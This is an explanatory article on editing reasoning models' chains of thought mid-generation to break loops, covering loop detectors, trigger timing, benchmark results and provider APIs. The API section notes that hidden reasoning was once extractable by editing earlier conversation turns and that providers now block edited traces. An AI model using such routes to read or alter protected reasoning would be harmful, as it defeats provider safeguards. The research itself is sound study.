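# Interrupting a language model's reasoning: inserting guidance into a chain of thought to get it past an impasse

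## How text is inserted into a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. On a hard problem, the trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Sometimes the model reaches an impasse, where it keeps writing but gets no closer to a correct answer. It may repeatedly recheck the same algebra, or switch between two approaches without finishing either. Because the trace is ordinary text, a program can pause the model at that point, add a sentence or delete a passage, and let the model continue from the altered version. Researchers have been testing this technique, called mid-reasoning intervention, since 2025, mostly on models whose weights anyone can download.

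### Why an added sentence affects what follows

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If *x* is the question and *r* is the trace so far, the probabilities for the next token are written p(next | *x*, *r*). The trace ends when the model produces a special token, the end-of-thinking marker, and the model then writes its answer in the same way.

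Only the text passes from one step to the next. (The software usually stores intermediate results to save time, but recomputing them from the same text would give the same results.) So the model has no separate record of which tokens it generated and which came from elsewhere. If a program adds a sentence *v* to the end of *r*, the next token comes from p(next | *x*, *r*, *v*), as if the model had written *v* itself.

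The effect reaches past the next token. Call the continuation *c*, with tokens c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. Its probability is

p(*c* | *x*, *r*, *v*) = p(c₁ | *x*, *r*, *v*) × p(c₂ | *x*, *r*, *v*, c₁) × p(c₃ | *x*, *r*, *v*, c₁, c₂) × …

and *v* appears in every factor. It acts on each later token directly, and also indirectly, because it changes the tokens in between. One word can tip a trace from one approach to another, and the rest of the trace then builds on the new approach.

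The formula guarantees only that *v* is part of the model's input, not that the model gives it much weight. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* that models often ignore inserted text even when it is the correct solution.

### The basic operation

An intervention runs in four steps:

1. The model generates part of the trace, *r*.
2. After each token, or each chunk of tokens, a rule called the trigger examines *r* and decides whether to step in. The rule can be as crude as matching the last word against a short list, or it can call on a second model to judge whether the trace has advanced.
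3. If the trigger fires, the program pauses generation and edits the text. It either appends *v* to what is there or replaces some of *r* first. The result is the new prefix, the text from which the model will resume.
4. The model resumes from that prefix, drawing its next token from p(next | *x*, *r*, *v*), and continues until the trigger fires again or the trace closes.

Rollback means deleting the latest part of the trace before adding anything. If the program keeps only the first *u* paragraphs, the model resumes from p(next | *x*, r₁ … r_u, *v*), where *x* is the prompt and *v* is the inserted text, so the deleted text no longer affects what the model writes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), which gave the method a general form, covers all these cases with a single function of the prompt *x* and the trace *r*. The function returns either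 a signal to do nothing or a complete new trace that replaces the old one.

The inserted text can be as short as one word. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked the end-of-thinking marker and appended "Wait", a technique they call budget forcing.

Here is an invented example. The question asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, and the model has written:

> 7² = 49, 7⁴ = 2,401, 7⁸ = 5,764,801. Next I need 7¹⁶, so I square 5,764,801. That is about 33 trillion, so let me go digit by digit … I think I dropped a carry. Let me start the multiplication again …

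The plan is sound in principle and hopeless in practice, since 7¹⁰⁰ has 85 digits. Suppose that the trigger looks for repeated work and fires when the multiplication starts over. The program appends the sentences in bold, and the model writes the rest:

> … I think I dropped a carry. Let me start the multiplication again. **Wait. Do I need the number itself, or only its remainder at each step?** I need only the remainder. 7² leaves 10, and 10² = 100, so 7⁴ leaves 9. Then 7⁸ leaves 3, 7¹⁶ leaves 9, 7³² leaves 3 and 7⁶⁴ leaves 9. Since 100 = 64 + 32 + 4, I need the remainder of 9 × 3 × 9 = 243, which is 9.

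The inserted text is a question, so the model still has to find the method itself. A stronger insertion would have included the instruction to reduce modulo 13 after every squaring. In real traces, models seldom recover this easily.

### How it differs from other ways of steering a model

An instruction in the prompt changes *x*, and its author has to write it before any reasoning exists. Inserted text can depend on *r*, so it can address a mistake the model has already made. It also goes in the trace instead of the prompt, and it can be phrased as the model's own thought. In one example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, the prompt includes "Ensure the answer does not use any commas", while the intervention adds "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" to the trace. The two methods can be combined. They differ less at the start of the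 trace, where *r* is still empty and the inserted text can respond only to the question. Most of that paper's experiments insert text there, so they test the effect of phrasing guidance as the model's own thought more than the effect of interrupting the model at a well-chosen moment.

Activation editing works at a lower level than text insertion. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer transforms in turn. A researcher can add to these numbers or overwrite them while the model runs, for instance to shift them in a direction associated with expressions of doubt. Inserted text also changes the activations, but only through the tokens. Anyone can read the inserted text and try it on a different model, whereas an activation edit has no exact equivalent in words and requires access to the model's internals.

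Critique begins after the model has finished an attempt. The model, or another one, reads the whole attempt and lists its faults, and the original model then writes a revision with the faulty attempt still in its context. Mahdavi and colleagues observe that such loops work only if the model can find and fix its own mistakes, and that weaker models need outside feedback to do so. Inserting only "Wait" has the same weakness, because it adds no outside information. The group's own system, SPLICE, is close to the border between critique and intervention in the reasoning. The model completes a solution, and a second model compares it with a reference. If the second model rejects the solution, the program deletes everything in the reasoning trace after the last useful paragraph, adds a hint and lets the model resume. This still counts as an intervention in the reasoning because the model continues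 from its original trace, without the rejected solution in its context.

### The rival approach and the usual tests

The main alternative is post-hoc filtering, which leaves the trace unchanged. The model makes *N* complete, independent attempts at a question, and a program chooses among them. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Best-of-N keeps the attempt that scores highest according to a verifier, which is a program or model that scores solutions. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, or about 81% for *q* = 0.1 and *N* = 16. Best-of-N with a perfect verifier would achieve that rate. Majority voting could fall far short of it, since a right answer that appears in a tenth of the attempts easily loses to a more common wrong one. Filtering requires no access to the reasoning, so it works with any model. It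 is useless when *q* is zero, but an intervention can still help then, because a good hint can raise *q*. Muennighoff and colleagues also expect more from longer reasoning than from parallel attempts, because later steps can build on earlier results. Any comparison has to count the computation used by both methods, since sixteen attempts take roughly sixteen times as much as one.

Much of the evidence comes from four tests, the first three of which Muennighoff and colleagues used for budget forcing.

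| Test | What it contains | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | An American high-school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 30 a year |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics of varying difficulty | 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7% | 198 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems, which the maintainers keep adding to | Depends on the release and dates used |

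One question on a single year's AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gain of three or four points may be one extra problem solved. Mahdavi and colleagues pooled the three exams from 2024 to 2026, for a total of 90 problems, and sampled eight attempts at each.

### What access it needs

Intervening mid-reasoning requires a readable trace and the ability to resume generation from an edited prefix. Mahdavi and colleagues assume only these two things of the model whose reasoning they edit, and open-weight models provide both. A developer who runs such a model joins the question, the trace and the inserted text into one string and asks for a raw continuation. Sending the same text as a normal chat message may not work, because chat formatting tends to close the model's turn. Some methods also need control over which tokens the model can generate, which open weights allow. Budget forcing has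 to block the end-of-thinking marker, and Mahdavi and colleagues block it for the first 200 tokens after a hint, along with a list of words such as "But" and "Alternatively" that tend to introduce a change of subject.

The large closed providers withhold both the trace and the prefix. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Developers can ask for a summary, and they can pass the reasoning back in a later request as an item they cannot read. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API (the interface through which a developer's program calls the model) also removes this item if the developer has inserted or edited content before it. For the company's open-weight model, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with the full trace, and notes that the hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

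Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for the Claude models, describes similar limits. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models. The full reasoning is sent encrypted, and a program that returns it with the result of a tool call must return it complete and unmodified. The server ignores any new text written into the empty field. Developers also can't insert text into the reasoning by prefilling, which means writing the opening of the model's reply. Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefilling, and earlier ones reject it while thinking is on.

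Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, likewise describes summaries and encrypted "thought signatures". Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* rules out requests that end with a model turn, and its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove prefilled model turns when they migrate.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains part of the company's policy as protection against distillation, the unauthorized use of one model's output to train another. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print an encrypted block of reasoning by editing the conversation before it. The API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before the block differ from those that produced it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several slightly older models. These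 rules don't target mid-reasoning intervention, but the server can't easily distinguish a program that edits traces from one that harvests them.

OpenAI does let users add a message while a model is working. Since November 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to add context to a query in progress with an "Update" button, which TechRadar describes in *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* documents an equivalent for developers using the GPT-6 family. The server queues the new message, finishes the item it is producing, and then starts a new response that takes the message into account. It does not rewrite anything it has already sent. A stretch of reasoning is one of these items, so a message that arrives during it presumably waits for it to end. The model also receives the message as coming from the user, whereas a sentence inserted into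 its reasoning would pass for its own thought. The sender cannot read the trace to judge whether the model is stuck.

A hint can also be inserted with the result of a tool call. A model that calls a tool stops reasoning until the result arrives, so the hint reaches it before it resumes. Google specifies that such instructions go inside the text of the tool's response, after two line breaks. But this method works only when the model calls a tool, which it may never do during an impasse.

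Unlike other hosted services, DeepSeek returns the model's reasoning text and, through a beta feature, accepts reasoning that the developer supplies, according to its *Chat Completions API*. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* requires the last message in the request to be an assistant message marked as a prefix for the model to complete. In principle, a program could stream the reasoning, cut the connection when its trigger fires, and send the edited trace back. A developer would first need to test whether the model continues reasoning from that text or treats it as finished and goes straight to the answer, because the API reference describes the field only as "the input for the CoT".

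## Recognising an impasse

A trigger has to fire on stuck traces and not on others. This is hard because a stuck model keeps writing fluent, plausible sentences, and successful reasoning also contains false starts, repeated checks and long calculations. Some impasses show in the wording of the trace, but others can be recognised only by following the argument.

### Five kinds of impasse

The easiest kind of impasse to spot is a verbatim loop, where the model keeps repeating the same text. Duan, Pang and colleagues give several examples in *Circular Reasoning* (2026). When they asked gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, for 250 decimal places of 1 ÷ 193, it correctly worked out that the digits repeat every 192 places, but then repeated a much shorter block of digits without stopping. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus ended its work on a logic puzzle by repeating "Opposite vertices" and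 "but then".

In a loop of meaning, the wording varies but the model keeps deriving the same fact. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave problem I-7 from AIME 2025 to OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small open-weight model. In the problem, the letters A to L are split at random into six pairs, each pair is written as a word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly stated, in slightly different sentences, that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. It moved on, restated the goal several times and turned to the pairs containing G, but then returned to the same statement. This time the sentences became identical, and the model did not stop repeating them. A trigger that compares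 strings of text would have caught only that last stage.

A model can also switch between approaches without ruling any of them out. *NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example, written by GPT-5, in which a solver looks for all whole-number solutions of x² + xy + y² = 91. The solver first works out that y must be between −11 and 11. It then checks remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4, goes back to its earlier equation, swaps the roles of x and y, and checks remainders modulo 8. None of these later steps eliminates any of the 23 possible values of y, although trying each value would have solved the problem.

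The fourth kind is persisting in a wrong approach. On problem I-5 of the same exam, OpenThinker-3 1.5B had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It correctly found that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must the four in even positions. Then it set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit zero. The model detected the contradiction, started over and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle about five more times before making a different mistake.

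These last two kinds need opposite remedies. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues described "underthinking", in which a model abandons promising approaches before working them through, and proposed making such switches less likely. That might have helped with the quadratic equation, but on I-5 the model stuck with an approach it needed to abandon.

Finally, a model can reject a correct answer it has already found. Duan and colleagues' paper includes a trace in which Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, works on a puzzle about twelve people who each either lie or tell the truth. The model finds two consistent solutions, reasons that such puzzles usually have only one, concludes that it must have made a mistake, and loops. The puzzle does have two solutions. One speaker, J, must be lying, which determines whether four of the others are lying. The remaining seven depend on whether L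 is lying, and both possibilities are consistent.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, measured the effect of such second thoughts indirectly. They took successful AIME 2025 traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, cut them wherever the model began to correct itself, and sampled 100 immediate answers from each cut. Most corrections barely changed the success rate, a few raised it sharply, and some lowered it. A lower rate doesn't prove that the model discarded a correct answer. The next section covers more direct evidence that continuing past a correct answer does harm.

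### Telling stagnation from slow work

To label examples of stagnation, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5 read traces with a prompt that lists four signs. A trace counts as stagnant if it shows these patterns for at least three consecutive paragraphs or steps:

- The model rewrites an equation in equivalent forms, such as x = 5 − y, then y = 5 − x, then x + y = 5.
- It goes back and forth between approaches without ruling anything out.
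- It restates the goal or the definitions at length and derives nothing new.
- It tests cases that it has already dealt with.

The prompt also specifies that "a long derivation is NOT a loop" if it is getting closer to a solution. The criterion is whether the set of remaining possibilities is shrinking. Trying the 23 values of y one after another counts as progress, even if it looks repetitive, because each attempt eliminates one. The remainder checks are more varied but don't eliminate any possibilities. The signs don't cover a model that confidently builds on a false statement, so the group uses a separate prompt to look for such errors.

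While the model is reasoning, NeuReasoner uses small neural networks, rather than GPT-5, to predict the labels from the activity of selected neurons inside the model. The network for stagnation had an accuracy of 86% and caught 94% of the stagnant examples. When it detects stagnation, the program inserts a special token. Fine-tuning has taught the model to respond to this token by summarizing its failed attempts, explaining why they failed and choosing a different approach.

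On MATH-500, the full system raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 93.3% to 96.3%. With all the detectors removed, accuracy was 93.5%, so the fine-tuning alone seems to have added almost nothing. Removing only the stagnation detector reduced the score to 94.7%, a loss of eight problems in 500. The same change lowered the score of a 70B Llama-based model by half a percentage point. Correcting errors within a step mattered slightly more than detecting stagnation for both models. The system also used 44% fewer tokens on the 32B model, but most of that reduction came from a third detector, which cuts reasoning short on easy questions.

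### Why models loop

Pipis and colleagues trace looping to errors in what a model learned during training. In their first mechanism, the model chooses between a hard step that makes progress and an easy one that goes back over old ground. Suppose the easy step appears in the training examples with probability *p* and the correct hard step with probability 1 − *p*. A model that can't tell the correct step from *n* − 1 wrong ones spreads the 1 − *p* evenly over all *n*, so each gets (1 − *p*)/*n*, while the easy step keeps *p*. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, the model takes the easy step whenever *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3, three indistinguishable options are enough to make the model go back every time, even though the correct step appears in 70% of the training examples.

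The group tested this idea on an artificial task. A path leads from a start point to a hub with five spokes, and the goal is at the end of one spoke. In the training examples, a walker moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. The hard step is choosing the right spoke at the hub. A model that can't identify it gives each spoke a probability of 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for returning, so it keeps walking between the start and the hub. A small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on such walks looped in this way. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely step, it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a spoke at random. When the group shortened the spokes, which made the right one easier to learn, looping almost disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect.

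The I-7 trace fits this account. Pipis and colleagues cut it just before the final loop and let QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs were used to train OpenThinker-3, continue from there. Under greedy decoding, all five of its continuations escaped the loop, while all five from the small model went back into it. The group also sampled 50 continuations from each model with some randomness and had GPT-5 check them for insights that the solution needs. It found such insights in 34 of the larger model's continuations and in only 1 of the small model's. The attempt was therefore still recoverable from the existing text, but the small model gave the useful next steps too little probability, which a hint would have to raise.

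A second mechanism produces repeated mistakes like the one on I-5. In another version of the task, the training examples show walks that pick a spoke at random, return to the hub if it is the wrong one, and pick again. Although these choices were random, the trained model slightly preferred some spokes, and its first choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub. Under greedy decoding, this small bias led to about 12 visits to the same spoke in an average walk, and accuracy fell to 44%. Adding some randomness to the decoding raised accuracy to about 99%. Changing the training examples to make spokes already tried slightly less likely raised accuracy by the same amount and eliminated the repeat visits under greedy decoding.

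Once a loop begins, it reinforces itself. Both groups found that a model becomes more certain of the next token as it repeats itself. Duan and colleagues link this to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Attention concentrates on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens, which in a loop are all repetition. The same group also found that words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually common just before sentences began to repeat, and that these words received unusually high attention. This correlation, across 50 looping and 50 normal samples, doesn't show that the words cause the loop, but it is a reason to doubt that adding another "Wait" will free a looping model.

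### How common loops are

The rate of looping depends heavily on the task, the model and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen and is zero in greedy decoding. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a test of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including square roots to hundreds of decimal places, large Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logic puzzles about circles of liars and truth-tellers. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a number or a statement looped.

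| Model | LoopBench, temperature 0.1 | LoopBench, temperature 0.6 | LoopBench, temperature 1.0 | AIME 2025, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92 | 62 | 19 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67 | 50 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 31 | 19 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 62 | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53 | 41 | 48 | 3 |

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, and it works well for the first three models. Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap, because the model still gives the useful step too little probability and needs many extra tokens to reach it by chance. In a version of the five-spoke task whose training examples sometimes explored wrong spokes, the model's walks at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

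Harder problems also produce more loops. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest AIME problems and 13% at the easiest. Phi-4-reasoning instead looped more on the easier ones, because it often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that it was about to give it.

Wolf and colleagues used a broader definition of a loop, which doesn't require identical text. They counted how many failed AIME 2025 traces repeatedly resumed from a line of reasoning that had already proved wrong. For versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, the shares were:

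| Model size | Greedy decoding | Sampling with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 7B | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 14B | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Larger models loop less, but even the 14B model looped in 28% of its sampled failures. A trigger that detects only loops would miss the other 72%.

Wolf and colleagues also show mathematically why returning to a bad starting point is so inefficient. In their idealized model, each time the solver identifies a wrong step, that step becomes less likely in later attempts. If the solver identifies the earliest mistake reliably enough, the number of attempts needed grows only moderately with the length of the solution. But if it finds fault only with steps in the second half, the chance of a correct first step stays the same for a number of attempts that grows exponentially with length, reaching about a million for a 40-step solution.

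Closed models loop less. On LoopBench, with their reasoning modes on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped in 5.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 4.7%, almost always on numbers, and neither looped on AIME 2025. The true rates may be higher, since Google and Anthropic return at most a summary of the reasoning, which could hide a loop. Both models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the much stronger models of late 2026 get stuck.

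### Detecting a loop before the text repeats

Duan and colleagues found that a trace usually starts circling before its wording repeats. They grouped the sentences of looping traces by the model's internal activations, so sentences with similar meanings tended to fall into the same group. The traces began to cycle through the same few groups while the sentences still differed. Their detector looks for this early cycling in statement loops, but doesn't try to predict number loops, because some calculations legitimately repeat digits.

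The detector uses an established statistical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which looks for a lasting shift in a noisy series of measurements. It works as follows:

1. After each sentence *i*, the program averages the activations in the model's last layer. A simple classifier, trained to separate looping text from normal text, turns the average into a score *xᵢ*. Higher scores mean that the sentence looks more like part of a loop.
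2. The program subtracts a reference value *r*, which is the average score in traces that don't loop, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero: *Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *r*).
3. It compares the total with a threshold *h*, set 20% to 50% above the highest total seen in a set of normal traces.
4. It raises the alarm only when the total has stayed above *h* for several sentences in a row, between three and five depending on the model.

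In an invented example, *r* = −1, *h* = 3 and there is a requirement of three sentences. Scores of −1.2, −0.8, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0 produce totals of 0, 0.2, 1.7, 3.7, 6.2 and 8.2. The total first passes 3 at the fourth sentence, and the alarm sounds at the sixth. A single odd sentence would have raised the total only until normal sentences brought it back down.

Across eight open-weight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops early, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also flagged 24% to 34% of the traces that never looped. That false-alarm rate is high for a trigger that would run on every trace, though Duan and colleagues describe it as low. The threshold was above any score in the calibration traces, so the rate suggests that 50 such traces per model were too few to capture how varied normal reasoning is.

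The problem gets worse when loops are rare. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into statement loops in about 7% of its AIME 2025 attempts at temperature 0.6. On LoopBench, the detector caught 74% of this model's loops and flagged 24% of its normal traces. If those detection rates carried over to AIME, 1,000 attempts would produce about 49 correct alarms and 224 alarms on traces that weren't going to loop. Some of those 224 traces would be failing for other reasons, but many would be fine.

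### Breaking the loop, and whether the answer is right

Duan and colleagues try to break loops by inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." The standard version inserts it after a number pattern has repeated 20 times or a statement 3 times. The early version, which covers only statement loops, inserts it when the detector triggers. They tested 50 loops of each type per model and counted how often the model then produced its end-of-thinking marker within a given number of tokens.

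For statement loops, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, early detection raised the completion rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 0.80 to 0.88. That is four more traces out of 50, the largest gain in the test, which Phi-4-reasoning matched. The other six models gained one or two traces. For number loops, completion rates under the standard version ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. The paper doesn't report how many traces would have ended without any instruction. It also says in one place that the test used random sampling and in another that it used greedy decoding, which matters because randomness alone can end some loops. Every trace in the test was a loop, so the results don't show what the instruction does after a false alarm, when it could cut off reasoning that was about to succeed.

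The larger problem is that the completion rate counts finished traces, whether or not their answers are correct. A model that is told to conclude can always guess. On the puzzle about liars, stopping Qwen3-32B might have preserved the correct result if the model had reported both solutions instead of picking one. On I-7, stopping OpenThinker-3 would have cut it off before it had any of the insights it needed. One of the number loops came from a problem that asked for 360 decimal places of √484,967. That root is irrational, so its digits never repeat in a cycle. A model that is repeating a cycle of digits has already made an error, and telling it to finish gives it no way to recover the right ones.

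## Choosing the moment

An interruption can come too early, while the model is still making progress. It can also come too late, after the model has used most of its token budget on a bad idea or has already found the right answer. A program can't observe any of this directly, so its trigger has to use something it can measure. This can be as simple as a token count, which requires no extra computation, or as complex as a second model's estimate of the answer combined with measurements of the first model's internal state.

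### Before and after a correct answer

Words such as "wait" often open a round of checking or a new approach. In *Beyond Model Scaling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when such rounds help by having DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer each MATH-500 question 16 times. They kept the questions that had produced both right and wrong final answers, and cut each trace wherever one of these words appeared. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, given the reference solution, judged whether the text before each cut already contained the correct answer. Extending the reasoning was associated with higher final accuracy when the correct answer was still missing. When it was already present, extending the reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, as was very frequent use of these words. The researchers found the same pattern on AIME and GPQA.

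This is more direct evidence that continuing past a correct answer does harm, but it isn't conclusive. The model generated "wait" on its own, so the word may partly be a sign of trouble that was already there. The judge's instructions also allowed a "yes" for reasoning that was merely consistent with the reference solution and could still reach the answer.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for a trigger. Suppose that a trigger pauses a batch of traces, and that a share *a* of them would have ended in a right answer anyway. If the intervention spoils a fraction *h* of those and rescues a fraction *g* of the others, accuracy in the batch changes by

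(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *h*

If 80% of the interrupted traces were going well (*a* = 0.8), an intervention that rescues 20% of bad traces (*g* = 0.2) and spoils 10% of good ones (*h* = 0.1) lowers the batch's accuracy by 4 percentage points. If only 20% were going well (*a* = 0.2), the same intervention raises accuracy by 14 points. A good trigger lowers *a*, which matters more as models improve because more of their traces are going well at any given moment.

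The main triggers, from the cheapest to the most informed, are:

| Trigger | What it reads | Extra cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The number of tokens or steps so far | None | Interrupts sound work |
| Hesitation words | The text of the trace | A text search | Fires on normal checking and misses confident mistakes |
| Uncertainty | The model's probabilities for the next token or the final answer | Little, or a short extra computation at each check | Confuses a hard stretch with a stall |
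| Uncertainty and internal progress | Answer probabilities and the model's hidden states | A small second model and access to the first model's internals | Misses confident mistakes and aimless switching |

The loop detectors in the previous section are more specialised, since they catch only one kind of impasse.

### Fixed intervals

The simplest rule intervenes every so many tokens, whatever the model is doing. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CyclicReflex*, apply this idea to probabilities instead of inserting text. Before the software picks each token, their program adds an adjustment to the raw scores that determine the probabilities of "wait", "but", "alternatively" and similar words. At token *t* the adjustment is

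δ(*t*) = *A* × |4 × ((*t* − *C*/4) mod *C*)/*C* − 2| − *A*

The adjustment follows a zigzag: it rises from zero to *A* over the first quarter of each cycle of *C* tokens, falls to −*A* by the three-quarter mark, and returns to zero at the end. With a cycle of 600 tokens, the push to reconsider peaks at tokens 150, 750 and 1,350, and the push to carry on peaks at 450, 1,050 and 1,650. At a temperature of 1, an adjustment of +1 makes the odds of a "wait" about 2.7 times as high.

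In the group's own tests, the schedule raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME 2024 from 42% to 53%, and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025 from 31% to 37%. Forcing a "wait" at the end of each stretch of reasoning did worse. On AIME 2024, it lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 10 points and a 1.5B model's by 6, and barely changed the 8B model's.

Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026) later got much worse results from the schedule. In *UPAIR*, they ran it on three models and five tests, and it lowered accuracy in all 15 combinations. They suggest that its settings may need to be tuned separately for each test, and Fan and colleagues' own results depended more on the length of the cycle than on its strength. If so, a fixed schedule is less simple than it looks, because someone has to find the right cycle length for each model and task.

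Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, compared inserting guidance at regular intervals with inserting it in response to the reasoning. They used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, some of which can't be answered from the text provided and should be answered by saying so. They had gpt-4o-mini, an older hosted model, reason in visible steps, and inserted reminders to check for unsupported assumptions. In the responsive version, a judge model scored each step for reliance on stereotypes. The program kept a running total of the scores using CUSUM, the statistic that Duan and colleagues use to detect loops, and inserted a reminder only when the total crossed a threshold.

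The trigger recovered most of the accuracy lost under the schedule on questions whose text settles the answer, and it intervened much less often. The group concludes from a further test, which matched the number of interventions, that the trigger isn't equivalent to a slower schedule. However, the schedule's reminder was generic while the trigger's named the suspected fault, so the improvement can't be attributed to timing alone.

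### Hesitation words

*TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a word list to decide when a small reasoning model should get help from a large one. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "alternatively" and "I think I made a mistake". The small model writes most of the trace, and the program searches each step for these expressions. If at least one appears in each of *k* consecutive steps, the large model writes the next *m* steps, and the small model continues from the longer trace. In the published algorithm *k* is 3, and in most experiments *m* is 1.

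Requiring a run of hesitant steps matters because successful reasoning is also full of hesitation words. Suppose each step in a successful trace had an independent 30% chance of containing one. A trigger that needed only one such step would fire on about 30% of steps. A trigger that needed three in a row would fire at about 2.7% of positions, which could still mean a couple of false alarms in a trace of 100 steps.

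The group measured this trigger's contribution on AIME 2024, with 16 answers per question and the settings it had chosen for a 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 model as the small partner. Accuracy was 23.3% without the handover and 29.6% with it, although the trigger fired on only 4.7% of steps. In both conditions the large model also wrote the first 20 steps and took over some others for a different reason, described below. One well-placed step seems to provide most of the benefit, since letting the large model write two or three added little.

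The comparison doesn't show how much the timing mattered, because the alternative was no handover at all. Giving the large model the same number of steps at random points would have tested the trigger itself. Zhao and colleagues also compiled the word list from small models' traces on AIME 2024, the same test they then used to measure its effect. The text TrigReason inserts is a solution step written by a stronger model, so the result provides little evidence about what inserting only "wait" would do at the same moment.

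### Pausing for a judge

Think-with-Me, the system that Wang and colleagues built on their findings about "wait", pauses at every such word and lets an evaluator decide what to do. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes one of a set of transitional conjunctions, such as "wait".
2. An evaluator reads the question and the trace so far. It can be a person, but in most of the experiments it was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
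3. The evaluator judges the trace on two criteria. Rationality means that the steps are valid and none are missing, the facts are sound, and the approach is practical. Completeness means that the trace contains an answer in the required format.
4. The program inserts feedback between special tags, and the model resumes. After ten rounds of feedback, the program forces the reasoning to end.

The two criteria give four possible statuses:

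| Status | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Rational and complete | Stop reasoning and give the answer |
| Rational but incomplete | Continue |
| Irrational and incomplete | A suggestion for improving or redirecting the reasoning |
| Irrational but complete | A suggestion for improving or redirecting the reasoning |

One example from the paper asks for the value of 1 raised to the power 2^235,423,523. The model remarks on how huge the exponent is and writes "But", which triggers a pause. The evaluator finds that the reasoning isn't helping and advises the model to use the fact that 1 to any power is 1, which it then does. That advice practically gives the answer, although the evaluator's prompt forbids this. The evaluator can therefore contribute knowledge as well as good timing. But it can't simply be solving the hard problems for the smaller model, since it scored only 16.7% on AIME 2024 on its own.

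Judging an unfinished argument is also difficult. When Zhao and colleagues had QwQ-32B rate individual steps on AIME 2024, it rejected 53% of the steps in its own solutions. Think-with-Me shows its evaluator the whole trace so far and pauses just after a stretch of reasoning ends, which should make judging easier.

#### Training the model to respond

Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to act on the feedback. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. For each training question, the model produced eight solutions, with the pauses and feedback included. Each solution earned up to three rewards:

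- 1 point for a correct final answer.
- 1 point for the correct format, with tagged feedback inside the reasoning.
- A length reward of 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest), which runs from +0.5 for the shortest solution in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer can't earn a positive length reward, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly.

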